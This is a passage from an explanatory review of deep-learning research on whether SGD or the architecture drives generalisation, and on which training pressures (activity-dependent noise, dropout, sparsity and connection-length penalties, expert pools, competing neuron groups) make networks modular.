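On the full dataset, the xy terms cancel, so g = 2ab. As the output approaches zero, so does g, and a² − b² stops shrinking. From a = 2 and b = 1, with a learning rate of 0.05, full-batch descent brings b to zero but leaves a at about 1.7. With batches of one example, g stays close to 2 or −2 even when the output is zero, so a² − b² keeps shrinking by about 1% per step, halving about every 69 steps, and both weights approach zero. With random batches of 100, the xy terms nearly cancel and halving takes about 6,900 steps.

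For deeper linear networks, Beneventano and colleagues prove that small batches speed up the shrinking by an amount proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. They also consider diagonal networks, in which each input has its own chain of weights. In these networks, full-batch gradient descent usually brings a weight in a later layer to zero before the first-layer weight. With two layers and ten irrelevant inputs, the probability that it removes all ten inputs in the first layer is less than one in a thousand.

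A penalty on the squares of the weights removes the irrelevant weights even with full batches. The same property can therefore be an implicit bias of SGD or a byproduct of selection for small weights. The result is less general for ReLU networks, because a neuron may be active on only some of the examples, and an irrelevant input may correlate with the target by chance on those examples. The weight from that input may then grow. Weights from pixels that are blank in every image never change without a penalty. Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 still showed the effect of batch size.

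Batch size could therefore change how modular a network looks. Full-batch descent leaves unused connections in the first layer, and a graph built from the weights would include them even though they don't affect the output.

### Guessing the weights

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) used a guess-and-check algorithm instead of gradients. It draws every weight at random between −1 and 1 and keeps the network only if it labels all the training images correctly. The algorithm has no path that could steer it to flat minima or simple functions, so it finds one kind of solution more often than another only if that kind takes up more of the space of possible weights. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, that networks generalise because good solutions take up much more of this space than bad ones.

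Chiang and colleagues used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, to tell apart two classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10 given 2 to 32 training images. They showed that a network of this size can label all the training images correctly and still get all 10,000 test images wrong. Yet networks with randomly drawn weights did about as well on new images as networks trained by SGD with a similar loss.

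These experiments are small because guessing takes so many attempts. If a random network labelled images by tossing a coin, it would fit 16 of them about once in 65,000 attempts and 32 of them once in four billion. For 600 images in ten classes, the chance would be one in 10⁶⁰⁰. Real networks do better than this when the images in a class look alike, but the number of attempts still rises steeply with the number of images.

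For larger tasks, with ten classes and 100 to 1,000 images, Chiang and colleagues used other methods without gradients. One changes a single weight at a time, and another searches at random near the best network found so far. Both produced networks that generalised about as well as those trained with SGD. But both methods improve a network step by step, so the result may depend on the path they take, and Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments don't directly support the volume hypothesis.

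They also suggest that volume might explain adversarial fragility. In a simple example, a boundary close to the data occupied over 10,000 times as much weight space as a safer one. The architecture might then favour fragile classifiers even without the bias of gradient descent that the proofs describe.

### What SGD adds

How guessing compares with SGD depends on the starting weights. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, used each method to produce 2,000 LeNets that fitted the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7.

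| Method | Average accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| SGD, starting weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

Chiang and colleagues had used weights between −1 and 1, which are unusually large for a starting point. Large weights make the outputs large, so the loss and its gradient almost vanish as soon as the network's labels are right, and SGD nearly stops. Guess and check gives the same results with smaller weights, because multiplying all the weights of a layer by a positive number doesn't change which label this network chooses.

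Peleg and Hein also ran SGD on networks they had found by guess and check. These networks already fitted all the training images, but further training raised their average accuracy on new images from 82.5% to 95%. SGD had moved them from common solutions to rarer ones.

Chiang and colleagues compared networks only within narrow ranges of loss, which they calculated after dividing each output by a measure of the size of the weights. They acknowledged that SGD would otherwise do much better. This normalised loss is low when the margin is large, and SGD tends to increase the margin, so the comparison leaves out part of what SGD contributes.

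Guess and check accepts any network without training errors, while SGD keeps lowering the loss after the last error has gone. Chiang and colleagues found that random networks also generalised better when their normalised loss was lower. Some of SGD's advantage may therefore come from selecting for low loss, and guess and check might share it if it kept guessing until the normalised loss was very low. But this can't be the whole explanation, because after a single pass through the data, SGD's networks had about the same range of normalised losses as the random ones and were still more accurate at equal loss.

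Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the network, using LeNets with 269 to 43,746 weights for MNIST. Wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD, but width had little effect on the accuracy of random networks and did not change their chance of fitting the training images. The benefit of width therefore came from SGD. Adding layers made random networks worse, and SGD-trained networks became worse or stayed the same, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. Small fully connected and residual networks showed a similar pattern.

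Chiang and colleagues reported that random networks also improve with width. Peleg and Hein attribute this result to the normalisation, which divides by the sizes of the weights in every layer and so isn't comparable between widths. When they divided by an estimate of the Lipschitz constant instead, the trend at equal loss reversed. Peleg and Hein base their own conclusion on accuracy, which needs no normalisation.

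Most of these training sets had at most 32 images, though a check with the easy pair 0 and 7 used up to 128. The harm from depth in particular may disappear with larger training sets, since deep networks generalise well when they have enough data.

SGD doesn't find every good solution either. When Peleg and Hein trained their narrowest network on 400 images, it generalised much better than after training on a few. The weights it reached also fit a small subset of those images, but SGD doesn't find such weights from the subset alone. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports a similar result for MNIST. A network that fits the full training set also fits 1% of it, but training on the 1% never produced such a network. The paper attributes this to poorer solutions taking up far more of the weight space when data are scarce.

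### Random sampling with more data

Statistical methods can estimate what random sampling would find without doing the sampling. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues took this approach in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They compared how often SGD arrives at a particular function with the function's Bayesian posterior probability, which is its share of all random networks that fit the training data. If 1,000 random networks fit the data and 600 of them compute the same function, its posterior probability is about 0.6.

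The two probabilities agreed closely, and a tiny fraction of the possible functions accounted for most of the results of both SGD and random sampling. Mingard and colleagues conclude that SGD is not the main source of the preference for functions that generalise, though they allow that the two methods may differ in smaller ways. Peleg and Hein object that the argument relies on an approximation for infinitely wide networks, which may not hold for practical ones. Also, because the probabilities vary by many orders of magnitude from one function to another, they could correlate closely between the two methods even if accuracy differed by several points.

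The amount of data may explain why these studies disagree. Suppose that networks with 80% accuracy are a billion times as common as networks with 95% accuracy. The probability that a network fits n independent images is 0.8ⁿ at 80% accuracy and 0.95ⁿ at 95%. For 30 images, each 95% network is about 170 times as likely to fit as each 80% network, which is far too little to offset their rarity. For 300 images, it is more than 10²² times as likely, so nearly all the networks that fit have 95% accuracy.

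Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested the role of data directly to reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues, who had applied simulation methods from molecular physics to larger training sets. In many of Yang and colleagues' models, typical networks with a low training loss generalised at least as well as those trained by SGD. In one example, however, they generalised worse than SGD-trained networks once the networks were wide enough.

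Pakman and colleagues allowed each weight to be only 1 or −1, so they could measure volume by counting networks. Their smallest model had 75,958 weights, giving 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and penalises combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally, the penalty on each one can be used to calculate how many networks have it.

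The training sets contained 30, 300 or 600 images from MNIST or from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. The networks that fitted every training image were concentrated around one test accuracy, so a network sampled from them at random would almost always score close to it. Pakman and colleagues found that, across three architectures, SGD's advantage over this typical accuracy generally shrank as the training set grew. But 600 images are only 1% of MNIST's training set, and these networks, whose weights could each take only two values, may behave differently from ordinary ones.

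In theory, random networks can generalise because simple solutions take up a larger volume of the space of possible weights than complex ones. Suppose a network has ten layers of 1,000 neurons, but a network only ten neurons wide could do the task. The large network can contain the small one. In a typical layer, the 10,000 weights that lead into the ten useful neurons need particular values. The other 990,000 can have almost any values, because the neurons they feed don't affect the useful ones. A solution that uses every neuron takes up less volume because it leaves few weights free.

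*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, a 2024 paper by Buzaglo and colleagues, turned this idea into a guarantee for weights with a fixed set of possible values. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended it to continuous weights. Suppose that a network of width w and depth d can explain the data. Madhow and Wang proved that random weights which fit n examples in a network of width W and depth D have, with high probability, an error of at most about

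wdWD/n

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. If the small network in the example has two layers, wdWD is 200,000, although the large network has about nine million weights.

The guarantee can still hold when some labels are wrong, even though the network has to fit those too. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the bound is roughly that share multiplied by W. With 1,000 neurons per layer, the bound is informative only if fewer than about one label in 1,000 is wrong. Madhow and Wang acknowledge that running this learner isn't feasible. Their theorem shows that generalisation doesn't require a special optimiser when a small network can explain the data, but it doesn't rule out that SGD improves on random sampling.

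The effect of network size remains unsettled and may depend on the setting. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that random search generalises worse with width and better with depth in matrix factorisation, a simplified model in which the network is a product of weight matrices. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, width made no difference to how well random search generalised, and depth made it worse.

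In 2026, researchers also applied random search to large pretrained models. They made many random changes to the weights, kept the best versions and combined their answers by voting. The results were competitive with standard reinforcement learning methods. But gradient descent had already trained these models, so the search began in a region where good solutions may be common. Its success therefore doesn't show that random search could replace the original training.

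## Training experiments that make networks modular

Gradient descent often fails to reach modular solutions, even when the task has separate parts. Researchers have therefore added pressures to training and checked whether modules formed. Most of these pressures act on something other than modules, such as noise or connections, but a few act on the modules directly.

### Noise that grows with activity

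Qian and colleagues used the task with four inputs and four outputs introduced earlier. Each output was a different random nonlinear function of its own input. The network had three hidden layers of 32 neurons and started fully connected, so its initial wiring did not show which input determined which output. Its neurons were leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative sums by 0.1 instead of replacing them with zero.

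During training, the researchers added random noise to the activity h of each neuron. The noise had a mean of zero and a variance of

σ²|h|^α

With α = 0, the noise is additive, so its size doesn't depend on the neuron's activity. With α = 1, it is called Poisson noise, and its variance grows in proportion to the activity, roughly as it does in the firing of some nerve cells. With α = 2, the noise is multiplicative, so its standard deviation is a fixed fraction of the activity. At σ = 0.1, a neuron with an activity of 4 receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 in the three cases.

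To count the modules, they computed the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the similarities between neurons' incoming weights. Each fully separate group of neurons contributes an eigenvalue of zero, so four values near zero and a jump to the fifth indicate four modules. Networks trained without noise or with additive noise remained mixed, while those trained with Poisson or multiplicative noise developed four modules, one for each function.

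### Why mixing can raise the loss

The reason is easiest to see in a network with one hidden layer. Noise ηⱼ in hidden neuron j changes output i by vᵢⱼηⱼ, where vᵢⱼ is the weight between them. As in the two-weight model, the cross terms average out when the errors are squared, so the expected extra loss is

σ² Σⱼ |hⱼ|^α Σᵢ vᵢⱼ²

With additive noise, |hⱼ|^α is 1, so the extra loss is σ² times the sum of the squared outgoing weights. This is ordinary L2 regularisation, also known as weight decay. Replacing two signals with suitably scaled sums and differences (a rotation) leaves this sum unchanged, so the penalty doesn't discourage mixing signals.

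With the other two kinds of noise, activity matters as well. Suppose that two signals, p and q, vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and that two ReLU neurons have to pass them on. In the separate version, one neuron carries p and the other carries q. In the mixed version, the neurons carry

(p + q)/√2 and (p − q + 1)/√2

Adding 1 keeps p − q, which can be as low as −1, from going negative and being replaced with zero by the ReLU. The next layer can recover p and q exactly from either version, and the outgoing weights it needs have the same sum of squares in both. Without noise, the two versions therefore have the same loss. With noise, the average extra loss, in units of σ², is as follows.

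| Noise | Separate signals | Mixed signals |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2 | 2 |
| Poisson | 1 | 1.41 |
| Multiplicative | 0.67 | 1.17 |

Mixing does worse here because the neurons must be more active to carry the same information. A third neuron could carry the negative part of p − q, making the added 1 unnecessary and lowering the mixed version's figure to 0.67 under multiplicative noise. But the separate version could also use a third neuron, as a second copy of q to average out some of the noise, which would lower its figure to 0.5.

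Linear neurons can carry negative values, so they don't need the added 1. The squares of (p + q)/√2 and (p − q)/√2 add up to p² + q², so mixing adds no penalty under multiplicative noise. In a control experiment, Qian and colleagues trained a linear network without biases to copy four inputs. Consistent with this argument, its connections stayed dense and mixed even with multiplicative noise.

Poisson noise can make a linear network separate two signals, p and q, depending on the data. When p = 1 and q = 0, the total activity is 1 if the signals are separate and 1.41 if they are mixed. When both are 1, the total is 2 if they are separate and 1.41 if they are mixed, so mixing requires less activity. In the experiment, a linear network became modular under Poisson noise when only one input was nonzero in each example.

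In the ReLU example, separating the signals lowers the loss under noise without changing what the network computes when there is no noise. Training with this noise therefore selects for separation, as long as the neurons and the data are such that mixing the signals leads to a higher loss under noise.

### Replacing the noise with a penalty

The formula for the extra loss can also serve as a penalty in training without noise. The exact formula is complicated in deeper networks because noise from one layer passes through all the later ones, so Qian and colleagues considered only the effect on the next layer. For multiplicative noise, their penalty is the sum of each squared weight times the squared activity of the neuron it comes from. Training with this penalty produced four modules on the original task, and they compared it with several alternatives.

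| Addition to training | Effect on the network |
|---|---|
| Squared weight times squared activity | Four modules |
| Squared activity alone | Modules, but some neurons became permanently inactive |
| Squared weights alone (L2) | No modules |
| Absolute weights alone (L1) | Few connections and no stable count of modules |
| Squared outgoing weights times absolute incoming weights | Modules, with some inactive neurons |
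| Dropout, which switches off each neuron with a probability of 5% | Modules |

Dropout encourages modularity because switching off a neuron with activity h changes that activity by −h, so the variance of the disturbance grows with h², as it does with multiplicative noise. Engineers already use dropout to prevent memorisation, so they may be favouring modules without meaning to.

Networks with sigmoid or tanh neurons, whose outputs level off for large inputs, were less modular than networks with ReLU neurons trained under the same penalty.

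Networks trained with the penalty still mixed signals where the task required it. In one test, the task rotated two of the inputs by 45 degrees before applying the four functions. The trained network combined those two inputs in its first layer, which had three modules, and kept four separate paths afterwards. In another test, the task applied the rotation after the functions, and the network mixed the two signals only in its last layer.

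### The cost in error and data

Stronger noise made the modules clearer but also increased the error. In small networks, Qian and colleagues measured the error with the noise switched off, so the increase came from what the network had learned. They ran the main experiments at σ = 0.1, close to the point where the two effects balanced. A penalty doesn't randomly disturb training, though a strong enough one could also move the network away from the best fit.

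Modules also required a lot of data. The researchers varied the number of separate functions, D, and found that the number of training examples needed for modules grew exponentially with D. To establish that an output doesn't depend on a particular input, a flexible learner has to compare examples that lie close together. Their rough estimate of the number of examples is

N ≈ βD(L/Δ)^D

where L is the range of each input, Δ is the distance within which the functions are nearly straight, and β allows for errors in estimating the slopes. If L/Δ is 5 and β is 1, four functions require 2,500 examples and eight require about three million. If the learner knew in advance which input belonged to which output, the number wouldn't grow exponentially, because it could learn each function separately.

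With enough data, the modules made the networks less sensitive to noise. The researchers trained some networks with their new penalty and others with L2 regularisation, both without noise, and then tested them under multiplicative noise. As the training set grew, the networks with the new penalty became modular and their error fell below that of the L2 networks. In a mixed network, the influence of irrelevant inputs cancels out only when the activities are exact, so noise disrupts the cancellation.

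### Low activity in neurons that cannot be negative

A penalty on activity resembles a constraint on brains, which have reason to keep activity low because firing uses energy. Nerve cells also can't fire at a negative rate. Qian and colleagues cite earlier work in which these two constraints together led neurons to represent separate factors of a task.

Suppose that two variables, a and b, range from −1 to 1, and that neurons need a constant offset to keep their activity from falling below zero. Separate neurons carry a + 1 and b + 1. Mixed neurons carry

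(a + b)/√2 + c and (a − b)/√2 + c

If every combination of a and b is equally likely, c has to be √2. The average energy, or average sum of squared activities, is then 2.67 for the separate neurons and 4.67 for the mixed ones. But if a and b are never large together, so that |a| + |b| is at most 1, c only needs to be 1/√2. If all the remaining combinations are equally likely, the separate neurons use 2.33 and the mixed ones 1.33, so low energy now favours mixing.

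Dorrell and colleagues developed a general theory of this effect in 2025. In their theory, whether such networks separate two variables depends on which combinations of their values occur in the data, not simply on whether the variables are statistically independent. The same pressure can therefore produce modules on one dataset and neurons that mix the variables on another.

### Sparse weights in networks with several tasks

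An L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, tends to leave few connections. In the tests with four functions, it produced sparse wiring without clear modules. *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026) found more evidence of modularity by measuring function instead of wiring.

Their network had three hidden layers of 300 ReLU neurons. It received two seven-digit binary numbers, a and b, and had to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b), with a separate set of output neurons for each answer. After training, the researchers removed each weight in turn and measured how much each answer changed. For each layer and answer, they selected the quarter of the weights whose removal changed that answer most, leaving out any with almost no effect.

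Their modularity score depends on how a selected weight's importance is divided among the tasks. If pᵣ is the share that belongs to task r, the score for that weight is

(Σ pᵣ² − 1/5)/(1 − 1/5)

A weight that matters equally for all five tasks scores 0, one that matters for a single task scores 1, and one that matters equally for two tasks scores 0.375. A layer's score is the average of its weights' scores, with more important weights counting more. To track this score during training, Shi and colleagues estimated importance from gradients, which takes less computation. The final medians over 30 runs show a strong effect in the deepest of the three hidden layers.

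| Strength of the L1 penalty | Median score in the deepest hidden layer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.277 |
| 1 | 0.481 |
| 5 | 0.883 |
| 10 | 0.874 |

The first layer changed much less, and most of its important weights served several tasks. A penalty on the square roots of the weights had a similar effect to L1, while L2 gave larger and less specialised sets. L2 also failed to produce clear modules in the experiment with four functions. It shrinks large weights more than small ones and seldom removes a connection completely.

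To check whether the selected weights could perform their task alone, the researchers removed all the others. At a penalty strength of 5, accuracy on that task stayed close to the full network's, while accuracy on the other tasks fell. Without a penalty, the selected weights made up about a quarter of the network but preserved accuracy on their task less well. These accuracies are relative to a full network trained with the same penalty, so they don't measure how much the penalty itself reduced accuracy.

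The parts also worked in new combinations. The researchers fed the addition weights' output into the multiplication weights to compute a(a + b), without retraining. At penalty strengths of 5 and 10, the combined parts were at least as accurate as the full network on the same calculation. The parts must therefore perform usable operations. However, people chose the five tasks and gave each its own outputs, which makes a division by task easier to find.

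OpenAI researchers took sparsity further in 2025 by training language models in which most of the weights had to be exactly zero. The parts that performed simple tasks were smaller and easier to understand than those in ordinary models, but models of the same size were less capable when their weights were sparser. The parts used for different tasks can still overlap heavily, even when they are small, so sparsity alone isn't evidence of modules.

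### The cost of long connections

In the evolutionary experiments with the retina, a penalty on connections produced modules and improved performance. Liu, Gan and Tegmark applied a similar idea to gradient descent in 2023. They assigned each neuron a position, penalised weights more heavily between neurons that were farther apart, and periodically swapped neurons to shorten the connections. The method revealed structure in networks trained on tasks such as fitting mathematical formulas.

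*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) applied the method to reinforcement learning. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons and controlled an agent in a small grid. In one task, the agent had to reach the correct one of two keys. In two others, one on a flat grid and one on a three-dimensional grid, it had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles.

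The penalty for a connection depended on the logarithm of 1 plus the weight's size times the connection's length. At a length of 1, a single weight of 2 has a penalty of log 3, or 1.10, while two weights of 1 have a total penalty of 2 log 2, or 1.39. An L1 penalty would be the same in both cases, so the logarithm favors a few strong connections over many weak ones.

As the researchers strengthened the penalty, the networks split into modules for different directions of movement. In one three-dimensional example, disabling one module reduced forward and backward moves by 83%. In a network for the key task, disabling one module reduced up and down moves by 95%. With a weaker penalty, the separation was less even. In one network, disabling one module reduced moves along its axis by 91%, while disabling the other reduced moves along its axis by 42%.

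Leaving out either the extra penalty for distance or the swaps made the networks less modular. Modularity also depended on the task. When Soligo and colleagues trained a network to play Pong, a simple video game that requires little navigation, they got one sparse module instead of several.

At the strength where modules appeared, the penalty also lowered the agents' average success rate by 11.4% on the flat obstacle task and 12.5% on the three-dimensional one, but by only 0.8% on the key task. Training took 17% longer, although the final networks had about 90% to 97% fewer parameters. The retina experiments may have differed because evolution there often got stuck without the cost, whereas these networks already did well without the penalty.

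As in the evolutionary experiments, modularity is a byproduct here, because the penalty selects for few, short connections and not for modules.

### Expert groups in a language model

Other researchers directly reward division into modules. One starting point is the mixture-of-experts model, a language model in which many layers contain small networks called experts. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a router activates only a few experts. The experts are physically separate, but they don't necessarily divide the work by subject. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a standard mixture-of-experts model as a baseline. When they grouped tokens by which experts were activated, the groups matched categories such as prepositions and proper names, so a text on any subject needed most of the experts.

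EMO restricts all the tokens in a document to the same pool of experts. During training, the router averages its scores for each expert over the document and keeps the highest-scoring experts as the pool. With 128 experts and a pool of 32, for example, each token still activates eight experts, all from the pool. Different documents can use different pools. The researchers varied the pool size at random so that the model would work with groups of many sizes.

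This rule could conflict with a term that standard training uses to spread work evenly across the experts. When computed over only a few documents, the term pushes each document's tokens towards different experts. Wang and colleagues computed it over many documents, so that each document could use a few experts while the whole collection used all of them.

The researchers trained EMO and the baseline on a trillion tokens each. Both models had 14 billion parameters, of which about one billion were active for each token. The researchers then kept only the experts most relevant to a subject, such as mathematics or history, and tested each model on questions from that subject. With a quarter of the experts, EMO lost about one percentage point and the baseline about ten. With an eighth, the losses were about three and fifteen points.

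EMO's groups corresponded to subjects such as health, news and US politics, although nobody had labelled the documents. These subjects therefore emerged during training, but the training procedure itself forced usable groups to form by making the model work with restricted pools from the start.

Wang and colleagues describe the complete model as matching the baseline, but it scored slightly lower on four of the five sets of tests.

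| Test | Baseline | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 13.9 | 12.0 |

Smaller training runs, on 130 billion tokens, showed the same pattern, with EMO ahead only on MMLU. A small but real drop in performance is therefore a more likely explanation than chance, though both comparisons use the same architecture and data.

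### Competition between groups of neurons

In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) divided a layer of an image classifier into groups without adding a separate router. For each image, every group except the one with the strongest response outputs zero. One term in the loss rewards one group for responding much more strongly than the others. Another term rewards even use of the groups across many images, since otherwise a single group might handle every image.

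In a test on 100 classes of photographs, a network with four groups in the second of its three fully connected layers labelled 57.8% of new images correctly, compared with 58.8% for a plain network. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a group about three times as often as chance would predict, although the terms don't refer to the contents of the images.

They compared this method with an earlier one that encourages structural modularity by penalising connections between predefined groups. To measure specialisation, they calculated how much information an image's class gives about which group responds most strongly, with a maximum of 1.39 for four equally used groups. By this measure, penalising connections between groups produced almost no specialisation. That network scored 0.05, compared with 0.04 for the plain network and 0.65 for the one with competing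 groups.

A damage test gave a less clear result. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the group that responded to it most often, then disabled the groups one at a time. The table shows the average fall in accuracy in percentage points.

| Training | Second layer, own classes | Second layer, other classes | Third layer, own classes | Third layer, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 32.2 | 21.6 | 19.9 | 13.1 |
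| Rewarded wiring | 37.4 | 15.5 | 24.5 | 10.6 |
| Competing groups | 22.4 | 11.4 | 27.3 | 9.2 |

In the second layer, the gap between a group's own classes and the others was 11.0 points with competition and 10.6 in the plain network. It was largest with the wiring reward, at 21.9 points, although that network's classes were spread much less evenly across the groups. Competition produced the widest gap only in the third layer. The group that responds most strongly to a class is therefore an imperfect guide to which group the network needs for that class.

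Specialised groups could not always work alone, either. When the researchers kept the competition terms but left all the groups active during training, the groups still responded to different classes. But the network performed poorly when only one group was active at a time, because each had come to depend on the others.

### What ordinary training leaves out

The experiment with four functions is the clearest evidence about training without added pressure towards modularity. The task had separate parts and modular solutions existed, but gradient descent found solutions that mixed the parts. The network could reach low error without modules, and neither the optimiser's implicit bias nor common weight decay produced them.

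But training that looks ordinary may contain a pressure toward modularity. Dropout is one example, and hardware whose errors grow with the size of its signals could be another. The architecture can also contribute. *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) reports a highly modular network of neurons in a language model that performed about as well as GPT-2-style models of the same size, up to a billion parameters. Its neurons can't have negative activity, and typically only about 5% of them are active at a time. The model also passes all signals between neurons through a much narrower layer, so the result may not carry over to more common designs.

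Some specialization appeared even without added pressure toward modularity. When a group was disabled, the plain image classifier lost more accuracy on that group's own classes than on others. The arithmetic network scored about 0.28 in its deepest layer without a penalty, although an untrained network might also score above zero because importance is never divided perfectly evenly.

When modules appeared, they were usually clearer in later layers. The arithmetic networks, the grid-world agents and EMO all shared more of their processing near the input. In the image classifier, forcing a choice between groups in the first fully connected layer lowered accuracy by 1.6 points in a single run, while forcing the same choice in later layers did not lower it. Early features are often useful for several tasks, so pressure strong enough to divide them may remove something the network needs.

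These experiments show that certain pressures are enough to produce modules, but not that the same pressures explain modules in ordinary networks. To show that dropout produces modules in a large model, for example, researchers would have to train the model with and without dropout and compare the results. Removing a pressure late in training would be less informative. Soligo and colleagues switched off their connection penalty for the last third of training and the modules remained, but the researchers had already deleted the weakest connections.

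## What networks gain from being built modular

Without an added pressure such as noise or a penalty on connections, training can select for modularity only if modular networks have a lower training loss. Researchers can test whether they do by dividing a network into modules before training and comparing it with an undivided one.

Dividing a network into modules might lower its training loss, improve its performance on new data or make it more resistant to noise. Of these, gradient descent responds only to lower training loss.

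Modules may not lower the training loss. As Qian and colleagues point out, a modular network is a fully connected network with some weights fixed at zero. The fully connected network can compute everything the modular one can, so its lowest possible loss is no higher. Removing connections can therefore help only by making a good solution easier to reach. If both networks have the same number of weights, a modular network may also gain by using its weights more efficiently.

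### Extrapolation from half the data

Qian and colleagues trained networks on targets of the form

f(x₁, x₂) = χ(ψ₁(x₁) + ψ₂(x₂))

where χ, ψ₁ and ψ₂ are functions of one variable. In the modular network, each input had its own block of neurons, and later layers combined the blocks' outputs. One comparison network was fully connected. Another had the same narrow middle as the modular network, but both inputs fed its whole first layer.

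One target function was a bell-shaped hill, e^(−2(x₁² + x₂²)), inside a circle of radius 1. The training points came only from the two quadrants where the inputs have the same sign. In the other two quadrants, the modular network's error was almost as low as on the training points, while both comparison networks did much worse. The modular network's blocks had learned x₁² and x₂², apart from scaling and a constant. Each block had been trained on the full range of its own input, so only the combinations of values were new in the other two quadrants.

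With randomly chosen wave-shaped functions, the comparison networks again did much worse than the modular network outside the training regions. Inside those regions they did about as well, so the training loss gave little reason to prefer the modular network.

About two or three of every 20 modular networks failed to extrapolate on the hill task because they had learned a different function that also fits the training data. In its simplest form, this function squares each input, gives each square the sign of its input, and takes the absolute value of the sum. It gives the right answer when both inputs have the same sign, but at (0.5, −0.5) the two terms cancel and the output is 1 instead of 0.37.

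The researchers also varied how much of the circle the training data covered. Modular networks typically learned the hill from half the circle, while the others needed almost all of it. This comparison left out the five highest and five lowest errors in each group of 20, so it excluded the modular networks that had learned the wrong function.

The shared layers after the blocks could have done the nonlinear processing. In a test with four separate functions, they did part of it when the blocks had only one layer. When the blocks had two or more layers, the blocks did nearly all of it.

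### How data needs grow with the task

Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, analysed a simplified model in which a network's output is a linear function of its weights. For a task with m input dimensions, the number of quantities to learn grows roughly as

Ω^(2m)

where Ω depends on the task. They estimated Ω at 1.57 for a task built from sine waves, so each extra dimension multiplies the number by about 2.5. It rises from about 90 for five dimensions to about 3,400 for nine, and an undivided network's need for data also grows exponentially.

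Suppose the target is a sum of functions that each depend on only b combinations of the inputs, and the network has modules of the same form. The exponent becomes 2b, which doesn't grow with m. Once there are more examples than parameters, the predicted error on new data doesn't depend on m either.

The theory also predicts the training loss. For a network with one output, p parameters and n examples, the loss is zero if p is at least n. Otherwise it is

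c(1 − p/n)(p + 1)^(−Ω^(−q))

where c sets the scale of the target, and q is m for an undivided network and b for a modular one. Take 1,000 parameters, 2,000 examples, nine input dimensions and modules that each use one combination of inputs. With the estimated c of 1.15, the undivided network has a training loss of about 0.51 and the modular one about 0.007. Modules can therefore lower the training loss when examples outnumber parameters, but not when both networks can fit every example.

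This prediction assumes that training finds the best solution, but in the experiments it often did not. On the sine-wave task, modular networks with random starting weights needed more data than non-modular ones to reach the same error. Gradient descent had difficulty finding the combination of inputs that each module should use.

Boopathy and colleagues therefore added a step before ordinary training to choose each module's input combination so that small weights could fit the data. They assumed that a wrong combination would require larger weights. With this step, modular networks needed less data than either alternative, although the amount they needed still grew with the number of dimensions.

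The researchers also tried a nonlinear version of the task and an image task, in which the network had to label six CIFAR-10 photographs at once. The test used class combinations that were missing from training.

| Result | Undivided | Modular, random start | Modular, chosen start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on six photographs | 42.6% | 45.3% | 49.9% |
| Test loss on nonlinear sine waves | 1.30 | 0.56 | 0.39 |

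Here even the modular networks with random starting weights did better than the undivided ones. But in the photograph task the modules also shared weights, so every photograph helped train the same classifier. Some of the improvement may come from this sharing rather than from the division into modules.

### Resistance to noise

The evidence that built-in modules protect against noise is weaker. Built-in modules should help in the same way as the modules that Qian and colleagues produced with a penalty, but their experiments with built-in modules did not test this.

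Boopathy and colleagues added noise to the training photographs and tested the networks on clean ones. Without noise, the undivided network scored 42.9% and the modular network with random starting weights scored 45.7%. Strong noise lowered these scores to 21.8% and 24.3%. Both networks lost about 21 percentage points, so the modular network kept its lead but was no more resistant to noise. Choosing the modular network's starting weights instead of setting them randomly gave an extra benefit, but this disappeared at a lower noise level, where both modular versions scored 34.7%.

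### Learned modules and matched modules

*Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) separated the benefit of having modules from the benefit of using them well. It used artificial tasks with 2 to 32 rules. In the simplest tasks, each rule was a different weighted sum of two numbers, and a label told the network which rule to apply.

One study compared an undivided network with three modular systems that had one module per rule. The first, an ordinary modular system, learned to set each module's contribution using both the input numbers and the label identifying the rule. In the second, these contributions depended only on the label. The third, called the matched system, assigned each rule to its own module from the start.

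Across about 20,000 trained models, the matched system usually performed best, especially when there were many rules. It also learned faster. The ordinary modular system did only slightly better than the undivided network. When there were few rules, the undivided network sometimes did as well or better.

Every training step used new data, so the networks couldn't lower the loss by memorising examples, and an advantage on new data from the same source was also an advantage in training loss. This is the clearest evidence here that modularity can give a benefit that gradient descent responds to. The ordinary modular system could represent the matched solution, but training did not find it.

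One common failure was collapse, in which some modules did little or nothing and others handled several rules. For R equally common rules and R modules, Mittal and colleagues measured it as

1 − R × (the least-used module's share of the work)

If four modules do 40%, 30%, 25% and 5% of the work, the collapse score is 0.8. Equal use gives 0, and a completely unused module gives 1. Collapse worsened as the number of rules increased. Basing each module's contribution on the label alone reduced collapse but didn't prevent it.

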